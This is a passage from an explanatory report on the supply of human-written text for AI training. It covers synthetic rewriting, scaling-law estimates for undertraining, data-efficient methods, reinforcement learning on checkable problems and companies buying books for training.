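Stanford HAI, however, judges that synthetic data is "still not replacing real data in pre-training". It says no definitive evidence shows that synthetic data can completely make up for a shortage of human text. Neither SynPro nor the rewriting law contradicts this, because both depend on human documents and the experiments with scarce text used models of at most 3 billion parameters. Even the 22-billion-parameter run at 10²² FLOP used about 75 billion tokens, 1/200 of what Llama 3 70B trained on. Moonshot worked at full scale, but its published comparison covers only factual recall.

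Stanford HAI goes too far, however, in writing that mixtures of human and synthetic text speed up training but do not surpass human text in final performance. The speed-up is well supported. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than a thousand models, found that when the training set was large, a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. But Roberts and colleagues report that the Meta team also projected a lower final loss for such mixtures. Roberts and colleagues' own 32 per cent model supports that projection at one budget, with a loss about 7 per cent below that of the model trained on human text alone.

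The AI Index also supports its judgement with SynthLLM, a family of models that it describes as trained entirely on synthetic data and still behind the leaders. But SynthLLM's results cannot show how a general-purpose model would fare without human text. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes synthetic text made from existing pretraining documents and applied to mathematical reasoning. Roberts and colleagues say the researchers used this text to continue training models that were already pretrained.

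Shumailov's team mostly replaced the original text and Gerstgrasser's kept it, so their results conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. In the Meta study, rephrased web pages caused no deterioration, but mixtures that included textbooks composed by a model showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict, after a single round and with human text still present. Gerstgrasser's proof rules out error that grows without limit over many generations, but not a one-time loss of quality. Keeping the human text may therefore not prevent deterioration if the synthetic text isn't based on a source document.

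In 2026 Qin and colleagues projected, from models of up to 600 million parameters, that paraphrases would stop helping models larger than about 7 billion parameters. But rewrites helped Roberts's 22-billion-parameter model. Those rewrites included tables and tutorials as well as plain restatements, which may explain some of the difference, but the result is still evidence against a general limit at about 7 billion.

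Nobody has published a study comparing rewritten text with fresh human text at the scale of the largest training sets. If SynPro's gain over repetition held at that scale, it would extend the supply considerably, but training sets that grow by a factor of 2.4 each year would use up the extra in 17 to 23 months.

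## What a shortage of text means for forecasts of AI progress

If developers use up the human text and can't stretch it far enough by rewriting it, AI's rapid progress would end only if nothing else could replace new text. Developers could still build larger models, find training methods that get more from each word, or train on something other than prose.

### Larger models on the same text

Undertraining means making a model larger without giving it more text. A scaling law can estimate how far this would take a developer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, modelled the loss *L* of a network with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens as

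*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write. *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss from limited text. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the stock is 300 trillion tokens. With that much text, the text term is 410.7 divided by about 11,300, or 0.036. The best model size is the one at which shifting a little computation between parameters and text no longer lowers the loss. This happens when α times the size term equals β times the text term. The size term is then 0.030, which corresponds to a model of about 1.4 trillion parameters. The total loss is 1.756, compared with the 1.94 that the formula gives for Chinchilla.

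If there is no more text, enlarging the model reduces only the size term, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.726. With unlimited text, a developer could reach the same loss by scaling up the model and the text together. The loss above *E* would then fall in proportion to *C*^(−0.154), where *C* is computation. Reaching 1.726 would mean cutting the loss above *E* from 0.066 to 0.036, which would take about 50 times as much computation. The table shows how quickly the gains from size alone shrink.

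| Parameters (trillions) | Computation used (multiple) | Predicted loss | Computation needed for the same loss with unlimited text (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.756 | 1 |
| 14 | 10 | 1.740 | 6 |
| 140 | 100 | 1.733 | 18 |
| 1,400 | 1,000 | 1.729 | 31 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.726 | 50 |

Villalobos and colleagues used the same formula to conclude that undertraining could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in computation before progress reached a plateau. Most of the slowdown would come well before the plateau. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that pretraining computation grows fourfold each year, which means a tenfold increase takes 20 months. The first 20 months after text ran out would bring about as much improvement as 16 months of ordinary scaling, the next 20 about as much as nine months, and the 20 after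 that less than five months' worth.

The factor of 50 depends only on the two exponents, so a different estimate of the stock would not change it. Correcting the constants changes it only slightly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed most of the original data from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. With their constants, the factor is 56, each term is about 0.011 at 300 trillion tokens, and the best model has about 22 trillion parameters.

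Extrapolation is a more serious problem. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a six-hundredth of the stock. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens between the models used to fit it and those being predicted. The formula also assumes that enlarging a model helps by the same amount however little text it has. Xu, Wu and colleagues found in experiments with small models that a lack of text hurts large models more than small ones (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). The benefit of undertraining may therefore be smaller than 50-fold.

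With ordinary training methods, a larger model can perform worse when text is scarce. When Kim's team trained models on only 200 million tokens, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model overfitted, meaning it memorized its training text at the expense of learning patterns that hold in other text.

### Learning more from each word

Andersen's comparison between ChatGPT and his son resembles the premise of BabyLM, an annual research competition in which entrants try to train models on about as much language as a child hears. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 24 million to 84 million by the age of 12. The organizers set the main limit at 100 million words, and Llama 3's training text was about 120,000 times that length.

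*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 competition, generally allows ten passes over the text. The organizers set this limit because entrants with more computation had been scoring higher, and because they thought it implausible that a child hears everything hundreds of times. They didn't limit computation, partly because, by some estimates, entrants are unlikely to use more of it than a child's brain does. If those estimates are right, children may need fewer words than models do partly because they do more processing on each one.

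The competition also offers slight evidence against the idea that the boy learned more because he could see and touch things. Entrants could train on pictures as well as words, but no entry in that category beat the organizers' baseline models. The evidence is only slight because captioned pictures convey much less than a child sees and touches. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more text, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than those of models trained on synthetic text.

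Kim's team asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. They prevented overfitting by greatly increasing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorization. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it, increasing model size improved performance again. They then trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well together as standard training would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models raised the figure to 5.17. The team repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and saw no sign that the advantage was shrinking.

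Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but it may not be necessary. When Kim's team trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text generated by a group of eight models, the single model kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage.

Kim and colleagues further trained an existing model, Llama 3.2, on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens and used together averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, against 39.2 per cent for one copy trained on 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the text needed. But about half of the improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from better settings and repeated passes over the text, which the 73-billion-token run did not have.

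Three papers from June 2026 report further gains, all at small scale. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of the model during training, taught most of them to imitate the previous version as well as to predict the text, and combined their predictions. After 960 passes in total, the combined model matched a standard model trained on 12.9 times as much text, or 16 times as much judged by average scores on three tests. Averaging eight separately trained models had already given a factor of about 10 on the first measure, so the new techniques contributed only a modest part of the gain.

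In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. With plain repetition, the loss was lowest after 16 passes and then rose. They then varied each pass by replacing some words at random, reversing some passages, and sometimes having the model predict a word further ahead. This lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.805. Xu's team tried hiding random words during the training of models that already used strong weight decay. In tests with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens, they estimated that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

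In late September, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how tokens lose value when they are repeated. A token in the second pass was worth between 87 and 102 per cent of a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24 passes, where *D* is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and *N* is the number of parameters. That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. A company that trains its models on more tokens per parameter can therefore repeat its text more often. The largest model in these tests had only 361 million parameters.

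Of these from-scratch experiments with new training methods, Kim's used the most text, 1.6 billion tokens, which is about one nine-thousandth of what Llama 3 used. Nobody has shown that a fivefold saving would hold at full scale, and if it did, it would delay a shortage by less than two years. But researchers can improve their methods more than once. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that comes from using text better, though they did not know how much.

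### Learning from answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning can train a model to get answers right even if no one has written down how to reach them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on two reasoning models, describes the best-documented early case.

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from a model it had already pretrained. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program then compared the final answers with the correct one or, for programming problems, ran the code. The training algorithm made the higher-scoring solutions more probable and the others less probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, emphasizes that DeepSeek used no human-written examples of reasoning for this model, which still became strong at reasoning.

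Training models on problems with known answers is the most direct challenge to the premise that nothing can replace human text. A model can make thousands of different attempts at one such problem and can discover a method that appears in no book. Villalobos's team cite an earlier example of the approach, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself.

Human text still matters, because a model can learn from success only if it sometimes solves the problem. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and there is no better attempt to reinforce. R1-Zero could succeed sometimes because pretraining had already taught it a lot of mathematics and programming. The method also extracts little information from each attempt. A pass or fail on a solution thousands of tokens long provides at most one bit, whereas pretraining gives the model something to learn at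 almost every token.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of clearer, more conversational reasoning. It later trained the model on about 800,000 examples that included writing and other ordinary tasks. A program could score the model's mathematics, but to score helpfulness DeepSeek then needed a second network that imitated human preferences. No program can check whether a eulogy is fitting or a historian has been fair. Reinforcement learning therefore still has the least to offer for good prose, which was the subject of Andersen's argument.

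### What happened to progress

AI models continued to improve. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with the use of tools.

The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. Phan's team had discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer, which kept the early scores low, and tools give a model help beyond what it learned in training. Even so, a rise of 66 percentage points in less than two years is hard to explain if the technology has stalled.

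The scores do not show what caused the improvement, because developers used more text, computation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning over the same period, and the leading companies do not publish enough to separate the effects. The scores also do not show what would happen if text ran out, since the largest disclosed training sets were still much smaller than the 2024 estimate of the stock of text.

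### The market for good text

Some prominent researchers agree with Andersen that AI is running out of human text but doubt that this will stop its progress. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, told a conference in Vancouver that AI had reached "peak data". He said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there was only one internet. But he expected AI to keep advancing by other means, including synthetic data and more computation while a model answers. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI.

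AI companies also buy and scan books to get good prose. In July 2026, TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article, summarized reporting by the American outlet 404 Media that buyers were ordering between a thousand and a million used books at a time through a data broker, with no preference for subject or author and little concern about price. Anthropic had earlier spent tens of millions of dollars in a year on millions of printed books, which its contractors cut apart, scanned and destroyed. An American judge ruled in 2025 that this was lawful but that downloading pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

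The quantities suggest that buyers want books for their quality. One supplier proposed to scan up to two million books for Anthropic. At 100,000 words each, they would contain about 250 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of Llama 3's training text. A company that only wanted more text could get it from the web for much less.

*The Atlantic*, too, licensed its articles to OpenAI in May 2024, sixteen months after it published Andersen's essay. The agreement also lets ChatGPT show and link to the magazine's work, so one can't tell from it what the articles are worth as training text alone.

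The shortage is worse in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3 per cent of web content and English for about 49 per cent. The owners of WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, do not share their users' writing with outside developers. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028. But Alibaba assembled a large multilingual collection for Qwen3, which suggests that a shortage in one language need not stop a developer who can use text in others.

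Paying people to write more would help very little. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They also suggested that if text became the main constraint, AI companies, which had been spending far more on computation than on data, would begin spending far more on data than on computation. That has not happened. TMTPost quotes an executive at the publisher Packt as saying that AI companies were offering about $10 per book for a permanent licence to train on it.
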